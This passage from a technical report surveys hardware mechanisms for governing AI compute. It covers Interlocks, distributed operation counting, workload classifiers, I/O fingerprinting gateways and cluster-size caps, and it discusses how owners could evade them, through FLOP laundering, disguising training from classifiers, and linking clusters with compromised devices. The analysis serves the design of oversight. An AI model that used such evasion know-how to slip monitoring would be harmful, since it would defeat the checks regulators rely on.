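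Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. If the share of computing power is a fair guide to cost, encrypting NVLink traffic would be acceptable under regulation, while encrypting memory traffic would need strong political backing. But memory traffic may not need encryption if the memory is inside the enclosure. An Interlock on that path would still have to inspect 3,000 gigabytes per second, and the estimate excludes the cost of inspection.

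One way to reduce the work is to authenticate only a random sample of the traffic. The sender attaches a code to every message, but only some of the codes are genuine, and an attacker can't tell which. If one message in a hundred carries a genuine code, the work falls about a hundredfold. But the data is no longer confidential, and an attacker who changes only a few messages has a good chance of going undetected. Petrie and Aarne say this makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

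None of this is based on measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the performance loss from mediating everything that enters or leaves the chip an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed.

### Work that never leaves the accelerator

Even a perfect Interlock on every external connection can inspect only the data that crosses those connections, and accelerators do a lot of work on each byte they receive. At full speed, an H100 can perform about 660 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. The figure is 2,200 for a byte from another accelerator and about 15,000 for a byte from the host.

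The owner can raise these ratios by reusing data. Petrie and colleagues propose a boundary that puts HBM inside the enclosure with the accelerator, so a model that fits in HBM can run for months while only requests and answers pass through the Interlock. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, enough for a model with more than 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. The Interlock could request direct reads of the HBM, but the 2024 flexHEG report says it is unclear how far anyone could trust the data from an accelerator whose design is secret.

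Moving the Interlock to a position between the compute die and the HBM would expose that model's weights to it each time the accelerator reads them. The hardest case is a computation small enough to fit in the compute die's own registers and caches. Once the data is there, the accelerator can work on it indefinitely without sending or fetching anything, so no separate die can inspect the work, wherever that die is placed.

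On-die memory is small, at tens of megabytes on an H100, so it can hold a small model or a small part of a larger job, but not a frontier model. The accelerator could also do extra work between receiving its inputs and returning its results. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if hidden internal state affected a result, it would be "challenging" to check whether the accelerator did what the owner declared.

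Hidden work is consistent with the mediation premise, which requires only that inputs and results pass through the Interlock. Such work therefore need not prevent the Interlock from enforcing a rule about which accelerators may exchange data. But it makes a rule about how many operations an accelerator performs much harder to enforce, because the Interlock has to infer the number from traffic that may reveal very little about it.

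### Smaller systems with a gate in front of the accelerator

Inspecting commands takes much less work than inspecting all the data. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that inspects the commands sent to a small accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. To start a job, the processor writes 12 values, totaling 96 bytes, to the accelerator's control registers. These include the locations of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes, some settings and the start signal. The bulk data travels over separate connections that the gate doesn't touch.

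The gate is the processor's only route to those registers. A separate authority encrypts each job it approves and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before releasing any of it, and rejects a job whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. In a test with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that the tester had altered or sent twice. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs, so the total delay is about two milliseconds per pass.

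El-Hadedy's adversary resembles the owner under a compute-use policy more closely than ISEA's malicious chiplets do. This adversary is the accelerator's own operating software, which is allowed to use the accelerator but may submit unapproved jobs. However, the gate is on the same chip as the accelerator, and El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks. Someone trusted must also control the gate's secret key and the chip's reset and configuration, and an owner would have ample opportunity to attack all of these.

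More importantly, unlike an Interlock, a command gate has to trust the accelerator. The gate can establish that the accelerator received an approved instruction to multiply two matrices, but not that it executed only that instruction. The gate also does not check whether the data at the approved locations is the data the authority intended.

El-Hadedy also describes ccAI, a system closer to an Interlock on the host connection. It places a security controller between the host and an unmodified accelerator to filter and check every packet that crosses PCIe. It is meant to protect a customer's data from the rest of the machine, not to restrain the customer. Placing a controller there would be harder on Rubin, whose direct connection to the host is 14 times as fast as the H100's PCIe connection.

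In 2025, researchers at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden designed a chip that confines an untrusted AI accelerator to its own section, or tile. *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma) gives the example of a voice assistant on a home server, where one accelerator turns speech into text and another works out what the user wants. Neither should be able to pass the recording to anyone else.

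The chip has 11 tiles, each with a Trusted Communication Unit between it and the rest of the chip. By default no tile can communicate with any other. The operating system opens the channels that an application needs, and the communication units block everything else. In the accelerator's tile, a small processor translates between the accelerator and the operating system, so the accelerator needs no changes.

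The communication unit takes up 7.7% of the accelerator's tile, or 0.10 square millimetres. Pauls and his colleagues derived these figures from a detailed layout for a 22-nanometre process, not from measurements on a finished chip. The accelerator performs only 32 billion operations per second, about one sixty-thousandth of the H100 figure in the encryption estimate, so 7.7% is a poor guide to the share of a data-centre GPU's area that mediation would take up.

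The Dresden design is good evidence that an engineer can enclose an AI accelerator without understanding its internals. But the guard and the accelerator are on the same die, so one factory makes both. Whoever controls the operating system also decides which channels to open. The design has the same blind spot on a smaller scale, because the accelerator can work on data in its own 16 kilobytes of memory and another 128 kilobytes in its tile without sending anything through the communication unit.

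### Prototypes and deployment times

The flexHEG prototypes described so far are much simpler than an Interlock. In August 2024, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. According to the 2024 flexHEG report, this prototype would not meet all the security requirements but would give other researchers a starting point. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 measures power use at high resolution, so it observes the accelerator from outside the data path. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated on-chip metering as immature, partly because of the lack of functional prototypes. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working Interlock for a data-centre accelerator.

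Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Their own estimates make that look unlikely. They estimate that building the hardware into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. The transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly than it has been growing, because older accelerators would stay useful for longer.

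A retrofitted component or a firmware update could be in use within two to four years, but only if it is easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, software to check the rules and an Interlock based on a network card. Their estimates for the separate parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them into a working system.

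IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a smaller programme of about $30 million over three years that includes an Interlock. The programme would aim for a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions and leave the production version to industry.

Neither route would cover every accelerator immediately. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), full flexHEG mechanisms would likely appear mainly in new chips, though some existing chips could get partial versions. Older accelerators would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

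## Usage logging: what the trusted die can know about a computation

A usage log could record the bytes a job moved, the operations the accelerators performed, and the purpose of the work. The bytes are easy to record because a die that forwards every message can count them and note the time. If the die also controls the encryption keys, it can record which accelerators exchanged the data.

The number of operations is harder to establish, because much of the work never leaves the accelerator. The purpose of the computation is even harder to establish. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. In both cases, the traffic crossing an Interlock is mostly large blocks of numbers.

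Petrie and Aarne give two examples of how a regulator might be misled if it relied on the owner to report how the accelerators are used. A developer with its own data centre could declare that 80% of its computing power serves customers and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is working on one training run. A record of which accelerators communicate might expose this, since a single large run has to connect them. The developer could also present the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs, one after another. Detecting this requires a log that traces results from one job into the next.

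### Counting operations across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne propose attaching to every message a record of the work that could have influenced it. Their distributed count has four steps:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The accelerator's Interlock creates a new session identity, a 16-byte label, and sets the operation count for that session to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
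3. When the accelerator sends data to another, its Interlock puts its entire log in front of the message. The log lists every accelerator whose work could have affected the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sources that are new to it. If a source is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The number of operations behind a piece of data is then the sum of all the counts in its log.

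A single running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back to A. The true total is 3,000, but if A adds B's running total to its own, it gets 5,000.

| Event | Single running total | Separate count for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
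| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

With a single total, A cannot distinguish its own 2,000 operations within B's 3,000, so it counts them twice. A session's count never falls, so the lower of two counts for a source is out of date, and keeping the higher one is safe.

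A session identity and its count take 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. At the full speed of an H100's NVLink connections, 30 megabytes takes about 33 microseconds to send. These delays could still add up if the accelerators exchange many short messages, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise the counts of whole groups.

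The accelerator may keep computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message can depend on work that is missing from the log at the front. The Interlock would therefore add an allowance for extra operations in advance, and cut the message off if the accelerator exceeded it. It would also hold back incoming data until the message had finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not accumulate across messages, because the Interlocks keep the highest count for each source instead of adding counts together.

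The total includes every operation that could have influenced the data, even those that did not. An accelerator that answers customers' questions for a month and then joins a training run adds a month of unrelated operations to the total, unless the owner restarts it first. The total can also be too low, because it omits work whose results nobody sends on. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate reasoning for a model to learn from.

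### Whether the local count is right

All this assumes that each Interlock knows how many operations its accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne state this assumption and suggest several ways to meet it, including using the accelerator's performance counters, the code it runs and its power use. None of these is both exact and independent of the accelerator. If every local count is half the true figure, the distributed total will also be half the true figure, even if the Interlocks combine the counts correctly.

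The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, and NVLink and PCIe traffic. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. They are also part of the untrusted accelerator.

The Interlock could instead read each kernel, a small program that the host sends to the accelerator, and calculate how many operations it requires. But, as with El-Hadedy's command gate, this relies on trusting the accelerator to execute only those instructions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that power draw can distinguish training from other work. However, power draw does not give an exact count of operations.

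Even an accurate counter may record more computation than an honest owner declares, because developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> because of this recomputation. A rule with a threshold has to specify which figure counts.

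It is also possible to test whether an accelerator is busy without trusting anything it reports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent puzzles to a GPU and timed the answers. If the GPU is doing other work, the answer comes late. They tried four kinds of puzzle:

- a search for an input whose hash meets a target, which takes many attempts in parallel (a hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes)
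- a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before
- multiplications of large matrices, which use the same circuits as most AI work
- a calculation on a large block of random data that the GPU is supposed to be keeping in its memory.

The researchers tested the first two on a T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. Running language models at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more. The clearest result came from the memory test, which used a 60-gigabyte block. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU's memory could not hold both the model and the block, so part of the block moved to the host, and the delay revealed this.

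The other three puzzles used a lot of power when run continuously, and the hash search and the chain of calculations noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test hardly affected speed or power, but it takes up most of an H100's memory, so it seems better suited to accelerators that are supposed to be idle than to ones with a large permitted job.

Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation. They acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one being tested. They present their measurements as statistical evidence of use, not as proof that a computation ran correctly. A late answer suggests the accelerator is busy, but an Interlock could not use it to calculate the operation count that the distributed log needs.

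### Earlier results disguised as outside data

Even if every local count were right, the log could still miss computation behind data that enters from outside the cluster. Accelerators need such data, including training text, user questions and saved copies of models. If the weights from an earlier run could enter as ordinary data, the new run would build on all the earlier work while its count started from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and propose two defences.

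One way to account for incoming data is to require an audited explanation of its origin. The Interlock logs the amount of data and its hash. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. If the hash of the inspected data matches the logged hash, the data adds nothing to the operation count. Data from another monitored job can instead carry a signed copy of that job's log, so that the total still includes the earlier operations. The Interlocks can also detect sources that appear in both logs and avoid counting them twice.

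Auditing suits a fixed collection of training text better than live messages from users. The other defence is to delay outside data. The Interlock admits data only after its hash has been on record for a set time, with an auditor or on a public blockchain. This slows the passing of results from one run to the next, but it does not reveal where the data came from.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts each run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and holds outside data for three months before admitting it. To reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a developer would need ten runs, each continuing from the weights of the last. They put the delay at 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the total is 27 months plus the time the runs take.

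A delay does much less to prevent smaller violations, because reaching twice the limit requires only one three-month wait.

A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from combining several runs in parallel, because accelerators training the same model exchange results so often. The Interlock could impose a delay this short itself if its buffer were large enough.

Long delays would also rule out many legitimate uses. A chatbot, for example, would be useless if questions reached it three months late. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data immediately and keep a running total. That total would have to stay well below the size of a model's weights, or a developer could bring in a whole model a little at a time.

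### Checking what the work was

Counting operations is enough to enforce a rule about the size of a training run, but not a rule about what a developer may train or on what data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to confirm that the work the owner declared took place, that it complied with the rules, and that the same hardware did no other large job. Hidden data centres are a further problem. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of checking workloads.

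**Manual audit.** Shavit proposed the original version, in which a chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector can later retrain part of the model from the transcript and check that the result matches the snapshot. In the flexHEG version, the hardware stores only hashes of the snapshots, and the developer supplies the full copies during an audit.

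An auditor can investigate almost any question this way, but may need to examine the developer's most valuable secrets. Skilled engineers could also spend a long time looking for a well-hidden violation. Petrie and Aarne suggest opening the logs only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or after a delay that makes the secrets less valuable. Retraining is also expensive. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi and colleagues (2023) found it practical for only a small subset of a run's segments.

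**Automatic classification.** Software could classify a job from measurements such as memory use, clock cycles and communication patterns. The developer would not have to reveal anything, but the classifier would sometimes be wrong. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish training from all other workloads. They used nine built-in GPU readings, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. The classifier was 98.2% accurate.

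The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples from other work. If that rate held in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 accelerators at any given time.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as other work, improving both the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. The final classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several GPUs, even with previously unseen disguises. It did much worse against single-GPU disguises based on knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, detecting between 43% and 87% when those disguises were previously unseen.

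After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught all of them. This supports Petrie and Aarne's suggestion to keep old logs and rescan them with each new classifier. A covert adversary would then have to worry about being caught by any future version, but an overt adversary could ignore that risk and keep adjusting a forbidden job until the current version let it through.

These results also hold only if the owner can't falsify the readings, which brings back the problem of trusting the accelerator's counters. And the classifier detects only whether the GPU is training a model. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of information too coarse for rules that prohibit particular types of training or use.

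**Declared computation with random recomputation.** The developer declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer between accelerators, and the Guarantee Processor checks a random part of the results by recomputing it. This can take far less compute than the original operation. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, but recomputing one entry of the answer takes only about 20,000. The verified declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each piece of data came from earlier ones, which the Guarantee Processor can check against the rules.

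A developer who declares the whole graph in advance can get it approved before the job begins. In some models, however, the next calculations depend on the data. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. For such models, the developer would have to declare operations as they happen.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would generate 10 kilobytes of records per second, so a job on 100,000 accelerators would generate one gigabyte per second. No single Guarantee Processor could store the whole graph of a very large job, so many would have to analyse it together.

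A more basic weakness of recomputation is that it can't reveal operations the developer never declared, because it only checks whether the declared ones gave the right answer. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to close this gap, called compute accounting. The verifier adds up all the declared and verified work and subtracts it from what the hardware could have done in that time. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run took place on that hardware. But the declared quantities may not match the operations the chips performed, so the result can be badly off.

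**Restricted programming interfaces.** The accelerator could accept work only through an approved software framework that leaves out certain operations or requires the developer to state properties such as the model's size. This avoids false alarms because developers can't express a forbidden job. But developers would have to rewrite their software to fit the framework, which would ideally support several kinds of accelerator. Adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, which many developers already use, would be easier. However, PyTorch wasn't designed to resist hostile users, so it may contain flaws that let them get around the restrictions.

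A framework also can't easily block training for a particular purpose. If it offers the matrix operations needed for permitted training, a developer can use the same operations to train a forbidden model on different data.

### A gateway for the whole data centre

In June 2026, a group of researchers proposed checking declarations at the edge of the data centre instead of at each accelerator. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

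1. The gateway computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves.
2. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. The data centre's operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. For each one, the operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a separate secure facility and reruns the computation there. If the rerun produces the same hash, the record was accurate.

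The gateway would also remove many of the hidden signals an operator could put in the traffic, and the design does not need a processor that both sides trust.

The verifier can check a small sample because misreporting on any real scale soon shows up. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

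With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however much traffic the data centre handles. If only 0.01% of the records are false, the verifier has a 27% chance of finding one with the same number of checks, and would need about 32,000 checks for a 96% chance.

The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes a false record. Rounding differences can make a language model give slightly different answers to the same question, so the facility might have to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which models gave identical answers when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stayed the same. The operator would therefore have to record all three.

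The designers also have to choose how much data each hash covers. Checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would mean rerunning a month of work. But if each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word), the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and look for a match, which would reveal the text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that covering at least ten tokens per hash should prevent such guessing.

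Storage should be affordable. By one estimate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs serving language models at full capacity would produce at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of original data per year. The disks for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The gateway records bytes, and the reruns connect those bytes to declared work. The gateway does not observe traffic between accelerators, so a secret job could run inside the data centre without appearing in the log. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of such a job from leaving unnoticed. They also argue that if enough declared work passes the checks, the accelerators would have had no time for anything else. That argument is weaker for a data centre that is often idle, because its operator has spare capacity. Their design leaves it to others to judge whether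 the declared work was permitted.

The gateway has been designed and simulated on a small scale, but not built. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second. The data centre in the storage estimate would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Commercial network equipment already performs several of the gateway's functions at high speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

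## Capability caps: limiting how much, how fast and with how many chips

A capability cap has to work while the accelerators are running, whereas a usage log can still be useful if it reaches the regulator weeks late. To enforce a cap, the trusted die therefore needs a quantity it can measure and something it can withhold from the accelerators when that quantity reaches the limit.

| What the cap limits | What the trusted die must measure | What it withholds at the limit |
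|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Operations in the whole run, on every accelerator that contributes | All further data and instructions |
| Speed | Operations or results per second | Part of the traffic |
| Memory traffic | Bytes per second between the compute dies and HBM | Reads and writes above the limit |
| Accelerators working together | The identity of the device at the other end of each connection | Decryption keys |

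A cap on total operations is the hardest to enforce, because it is only as accurate as the FLOP count behind it. But a rule-setter can limit the total without counting operations, because the total can't exceed the number of accelerators multiplied by their top speed and the running time. If a rule lets at most 1,000 accelerators work together, and each can sustain 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, they would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 would need less than 12 days. A falsified counter doesn't affect this limit, because the limit is calculated from the accelerators' top speed.

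Capping memory traffic is in practice a way to limit speed. Only a die between the compute dies and the HBM can impose such a cap from outside the accelerator.

### Giving keys only to approved accelerators

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to form a cluster in which accelerators can exchange data only with approved partners:

1. The developer declares which accelerators will send data to which others, using a unique identity for each device.
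2. Each Guarantee Processor finds its own accelerator's recipients in the declaration. It asks an outside governance system for permission to send to them, and whether any limits on bandwidth or time apply.
3. The governance system returns a certificate of approval and the recipients' public keys.
4. The Guarantee Processor creates a random session key, which its Interlock will use to encrypt everything the accelerator sends. It encrypts a copy of this key for each approved recipient.
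5. The recipients' Guarantee Processors decrypt their copies, check the approval if the rules require it, and load the key into their own Interlocks.

If the limit is 1,000 accelerators, the governance system won't approve the 1,001st. The owner can still plug it in, but it will receive only encrypted data it can't read.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, in which each accelerator periodically checks the current limit and restricts or shuts down its connections if a regulator has lowered it. They also describe a fixed set of accelerators, which needs no such updates. However, accelerators in large clusters fail fairly often, and it is not clear how an owner could securely replace one in a fixed set. Even without a cap, designers may add some of the encryption it would require, because customers who want to keep a model secret while it runs on several GPUs also need it.

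Each accelerator uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators at once. This saves work but makes a break-in more damaging. An attacker who compromises one accelerator gets the keys of every accelerator that sends data to it, and can read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of their past messages with a private key that nobody else holds. These signatures would reveal forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading messages.

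The cap has a similar weakness. An owner with several approved clusters could train copies of the same model in each, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between them. Two clusters of 1,000 accelerators would then work as one of 2,000, even though nearly all the accelerators still complied with the cap. Evasion could therefore take much less effort than under a scheme that forces the owner to tamper with every device.

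If the rule allows some traffic between clusters, the owner might be able to get around it without tampering with anything. Suppose each cluster may exchange one gigabyte per second with the outside. The gradients for the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 gigabytes, as much as its weights, so sending them once would take 13.5 minutes. A training step in a run of that size takes seconds, so exchanging gradients at every step would make training far too slow. But researchers are developing decentralised training methods that communicate much less. If the clusters exchanged gradients only once every 500 steps, the delay would average 1.6 seconds per step. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licences.

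### How much throttling slows an accelerator

The best measurements of speed caps come from *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University paper published in July 2026. It simulated an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, and restricted one resource at a time. It tested the prompt-reading phase (prefill), in which a language model processes all the words of a request together, and the token-writing phase (decode), in which the model produces the answer one token at a time.

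| Resource cut to one eighth | Loss of speed, prompt reading | Loss of speed, token writing |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% |
| Off-chip memory clock | 60% | 68% |
| Clock of the chip's internal network | 87% | 59% |
| Size of the shared on-chip cache | 80% | 3% |
| Speed of response of that cache (eight times the delay) | 3% | 80% |

A job takes about one and a half times as long with a 34% loss of speed, and five times as long with an 80% loss. A loss of 87% is close to the most that an eightfold cut could cause. So the strongest controls inside the chip slowed jobs far more than limiting memory bandwidth did, although none of them reached an 80% loss in both phases. Slowing the memory's clock had more effect than limiting its bandwidth, but less than the best on-chip control for either phase.

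The difference comes from arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. For example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, stored at one byte each, has 67 million weights. To write the next token for one user, the accelerator fetches every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 2. To read a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it uses every weight 4,096 times. The inputs and outputs double the number of bytes moved, so the intensity is 4,096 rather than 8,192.

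For an H100, the break-even point is about 660 operations per byte. A program that does fewer has to wait for data, while one that does more leaves some of the memory bandwidth unused. Cutting the bandwidth to one eighth raises the break-even point to 5,280. Writing tokens for one user would then take eight times as long, but reading the prompt would lose only about 22% of its speed, because it does 4,096 operations per byte, which is not far below the new break-even point.

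This calculation is idealised. In the simulation, token writing took only about twice as long, probably because it already spent much of its time waiting for individual pieces of data to arrive. Changing the bandwidth has little effect on this wait, but a longer cache delay makes it much longer.

The strongest controls are inside the accelerator, so a trusted die that uses them must rely on the accelerator's designer. Shrinking the cache and slowing the off-chip memory might work best together, because doing both in the prompt-reading phase reduces speed by more than their separate effects would predict.

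All these figures come from a simulator, not from a modified chip. The A100 is several generations old, so the exact figures may differ on newer designs. The detailed tests covered two matrix multiplication programs. Estimates for three complete language models showed similar trends, but the researchers did not test training. Training processes many tokens together, as prompt reading does, so a limit on memory bandwidth would probably have relatively little effect on it. The researchers also assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, even with physical access.

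### Limiting traffic outside the package

A die that controls only the connections out of the package has even less influence on a model that fits in one accelerator. Suppose an H100 holds a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. Generating a token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H100 can generate at most about 14,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 57 kilobytes per second. The host connection can carry 128 gigabytes per second, so cutting it to one eighth of its capacity would not slow the model.

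To halve the model's speed, the die would have to limit the connection to about 28 kilobytes per second. At that rate, loading the model would take 29 days. The die would therefore need one limit for loading and another for running, and a way to tell which one is happening.

Limits on connections work much better when a model is spread over many accelerators. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculates the maximum output speed of the company's mixture-of-experts model when each accelerator holds one expert. The maximum is 67 tokens per second with network cards that carry 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 with links that carry 900 gigabytes per second. The calculation assumes that communication limits the speed, and DeepSeek did not test the higher figure.

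### The H800

DeepSeek also provides the best-known example of developers working around a fixed cap. To comply with export rules, NVIDIA sold the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink bandwidth reduced from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek (2024) trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The first and longest stage of training took less than two months, and the whole run used 2.788 million GPU hours. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed other open models and was comparable to leading closed ones.

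DeepSeek designed the model and its software around the slow links. It avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across GPUs during training, because that requires very fast connections. It divided the model's 256 specialised sub-networks among eight servers and sent each token to no more than four of them. It also sent some data in a more compact format and scheduled most communication during computation, so the GPUs rarely had to wait. Each server had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

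During training, these workarounds used up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each GPU for communication instead of calculations. DeepSeek did not train the same model on unrestricted H100s, so it is hard to know how much the cap slowed the work overall. The cap was also rather mild, since the H800 kept nearly half the NVLink bandwidth and NVIDIA did not restrict the network between servers. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against a fixed set of chips that allows almost no traffic to the outside.

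NVIDIA had less success with a limiter on its new gaming GPUs. From February 2021, the limiter halved the speed at which they could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to ForkLog. The software company NiceHash completely bypassed it a little over a year later, TechSpot reported in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

### Fixed caps weaken as algorithms improve

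Even a cap that nobody evades becomes less restrictive over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run at the limit after *t* years is equivalent to a larger run today:

equivalent size today = cap × *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four of them into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end.

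The table applies these rates to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over three years. The last column shows how low the rule-setter would have to set the cap to keep it as restrictive as it is today.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Equivalent size today after three years | Cap needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
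| Epoch AI | 10× | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last for three years, and the MIRI figure looks absurd when extended that far. But even the slowest of the four would make the cap about 16 times looser over that period. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The lowered cap would still allow a run twice that size at Tadepalli's rate, but at Epoch AI's rate the cap would be about a thirtieth of that size and would affect many developers who are far from the frontier.

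The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli weights the cost of running models and the cost of training them equally. MIRI looks at the least computing power any model has needed to reach an existing level of capability. MIRI's measure seems closer to what a capped developer would be trying to do, although its estimate depends on rough figures for how much computing power each model used.

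Catching up can take especially little computing power if the developer can learn from a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% as much computing power to train. So how well a cap limits one developer may depend on what uncapped developers release.

Very tight caps might weaken more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten years of progress might have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for language models in general. But 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is ten billion times smaller than the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Epoch AI points out that the experiments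 stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations.

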